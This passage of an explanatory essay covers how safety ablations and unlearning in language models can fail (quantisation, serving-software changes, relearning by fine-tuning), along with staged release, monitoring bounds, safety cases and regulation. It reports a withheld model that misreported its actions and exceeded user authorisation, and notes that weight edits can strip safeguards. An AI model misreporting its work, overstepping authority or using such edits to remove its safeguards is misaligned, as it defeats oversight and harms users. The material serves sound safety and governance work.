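Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the small size of the edits. Unlearning methods change the weights very little in order to keep the model useful. Three popular benchmarks used learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵, compared with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the ordinary training of Llama 3 8B. Rounding during quantisation tends to map the original and edited weights to the same values. *QUAIL* (2026), a later paper on unlearning that withstands quantisation, gives the same explanation and adds that the original and edited models can become indistinguishable once quantised.

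This explanation is probably incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between permitted values 0.1 apart, a change of 0.002 moves only 2% of them to a different rounded value. But each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.002. Rounding may restore knowledge by adding noise to a delicate edit as well as by erasing the edit.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues also tried using a larger learning rate but updating only the modules most relevant to the text the model should forget. This reduced the recovery of knowledge, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and the edited models were unstable.

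Some ablations should survive rounding better than these small edits do. In the scheme above, a weight that developers have set to zero stays at zero, but not every scheme keeps it there. The formula in *QUAIL* counts steps from the smallest weight in the group, so if that weight is −0.75 and the steps are 0.1, the permitted values nearest to zero are −0.05 and 0.05. A neuron whose output weights had been set to zero would start writing to the residual stream again, although it would write something different from before. Developers can avoid this by using a scheme that includes zero or by removing the neuron from the weight matrix.

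Projecting out a direction is more vulnerable to quantisation. The edit changes many weights slightly, and quantisation rounds each one separately, so the component's output along that direction is no longer exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues did not test edits of this kind, so developers would have to measure the remaining output along the direction and the model's behaviour after quantisation.

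Run-time ablation depends on the serving software as well as the weights. If engineers move the model to a program that lacks the ablation code, the ablated component becomes active again. If the new program numbers the attention heads differently, the code may disable the wrong ones. Neither mistake necessarily causes an error message. A simple safeguard is to send the model a fixed input every time the service starts and check that the ablated component's output equals the replacement value.

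That check would not detect a behaviour that later fine-tuning had rebuilt elsewhere in the network. In the relearning tests, fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had removed, so developers need to repeat the behavioural tests after any further training, including training by customers. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use edits of this kind to remove its safeguards, as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports.

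### Evidence for a release decision

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim. A few hundred tests can support a modest claim, such as "This version, at 4 bits and on this software, writes insecure code less often than the last one." A claim such as "This model cannot help anyone make a pathogen" needs far more evidence. Writing down the claim before testing stops developers from switching to a weaker one after they see the results.

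| Question | Evidence | Reason to hold the release |
|---|---|---|
| Did the choice of components matter? | Ablation of random components, and of components that matter for an unrelated task | The controls improve behaviour almost as much |
| Does the edit hold on new inputs? | Whole kinds of input that played no part in the search, plus a determined attempt to break it | Any important kind exceeds the agreed failure rate |
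| Does the model recognise the tests? | Tests with recognition suppressed, before and after the edit | The improvement disappears |
| What have users lost? | A retain set that includes the legitimate uses closest to the unsafe one | A loss that the developer would not accept if users reported it |
| Can the behaviour return? | Relearning test, compared with a data-filtered model where one exists | Fast recovery, if customers or attackers can train the model |
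| Did the tests use the served version? | Main tests repeated on the final weights and software | Results differ from those for the tested version |

The fictional coding model from the start shows how the same results can justify one release and not another. Ablating twelve attention heads cut insecure code to 8% on the forget set, and the effect partly carried over to requests in new languages. A company that serves the model only through its own website could reasonably release it as an improvement after testing the final version. The company would still need another program to check the code for security holes, because 8% is much too high for the edit to be the only protection.

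The company could not publish the weights and claim that the habit was gone, because brief fine-tuning brought most of it back.

The retain set deserves more attention than it usually gets. The loss in Google Photos would not have shown up in a general score, because primates are a small part of what people photograph. In the coding model, the twelve heads might also help with the closest legitimate uses, such as explaining a security hole to a student or writing deliberately vulnerable programs for a training course.

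### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release gives the edited model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The model handles real requests, and many more than it could in testing. If it receives 1% of a million daily requests, it handles 10,000 a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

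Someone also has to notice the failure. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, reaching the same 95% takes six days. More generally, n requests without an alarm give an upper bound of 3/(n × r) on the failure rate, where r is the share of failures that the monitor catches. Developers have to measure r separately by testing the monitor on known failures, and r may be much lower for kinds of failure they haven't thought of. The first users may also be unrepresentative. For example, a group of company staff will include few attackers.

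After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures its staff had seen into new tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for its frontier models: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

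Developers can usually deal with a bad software update by restoring the previous version, but undoing an ablation that damaged something important also brings back the unsafe behaviour it was meant to remove. Developers therefore need to decide in advance what to fall back on. They could use an older model that they consider safe, turn off a feature such as internet access, or stop the service.

How quickly a model can be stopped also matters. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build one. A service with a million customer requests a day would receive about 400 in that time. The longer delay is usually between the first failure and the order to stop, and better monitoring is the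 only way to shorten it.

### Safety cases and rules for changed models

Developers can organise all of this evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI, and says the conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Under the 3/n bound, tests alone can't establish a limit of one in a million without millions of independent trials, so the argument has to draw on other evidence, such as what an attacker can reach and which other protections would have to fail.

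OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, sets out the procedure:

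1. The training team writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. A different team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
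4. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The dissenting report would suit ablation because the person who found a component has an obvious incentive to believe the finding is right. A second researcher could choose the control components and the held-out inputs. The rule about new problems also fits, since a change of quantisation or serving software could invalidate the evidence for an edit. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend ablation only for investigating serious incidents, where researchers should use targeted ablation or resampling to find the cause.

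Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing the proposal might not be enough but would be far better than current practice. OpenAI says in its November post that it now uses safety cases. That month it also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement those cases. One of them, Goodfire, will examine the internals of OpenAI's models. The assessors will have access to some checkpoints, code and training data, though Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

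The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a company that makes a medical device with AI in it to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make after approval, how it will make and test each one, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

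A developer could write a plan for ablation similar to those the FDA reviews for medical devices. It might allow engineers to disable up to twenty attention heads to reduce insecure code, if the retain score falls by no more than two points and the served version passes a fixed set of tests. The main advantage is that the developer sets the limits before it knows the results. But testing would be harder than for a medical device, which has a specific purpose, because people use a chat model for almost anything. The FDA also decides whether a device maker's plan is adequate, whereas OpenAI's own executives decide on its safety cases.

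The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally make a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ablation uses far less. For a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, a third is about 3 × 10²⁴. Running a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens to search for components takes about 2 × 10¹⁸, less than a millionth as much. Yet disabling a few components can remove a model's refusals, so computation is a poor measure of how much an edit changes the risk.

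The original developer's duties depend more on the effect of a change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet its obligations in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Whether an ablation would require a revision presumably depends on how it affects capabilities or risk, which the developer can learn only by testing for side effects as well as the intended effect.

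### Whether developers ship ablated models

No developer is publicly known to ship a general-purpose language model with a component ablated as a safeguard. Companies don't describe every step in preparing a model, so one may have done this without disclosing it. Anthropic names refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as the ways companies now limit access to dangerous capabilities, and it has not used GRAM's removable modules in any Claude model.

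OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to try an edit in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and gone beyond what users authorised. OpenAI withheld the whole model and said it hoped to do more reinforcement learning from the same base model.

Serving an edited model to the public is technically possible. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic offered a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The demonstration had no safety purpose and amplified a feature instead of disabling one.

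If a company deployed a model with an ablation as a safeguard, people outside the company would probably be unable to tell. If the weights were published, they could compare them with those of an earlier version, but users of a website see only the answers, which might look the same after an ablation as after retraining. If the company gave outside assessors the weights from before and after the edit, along with the code that serves the model, the assessors could check for the ablation.
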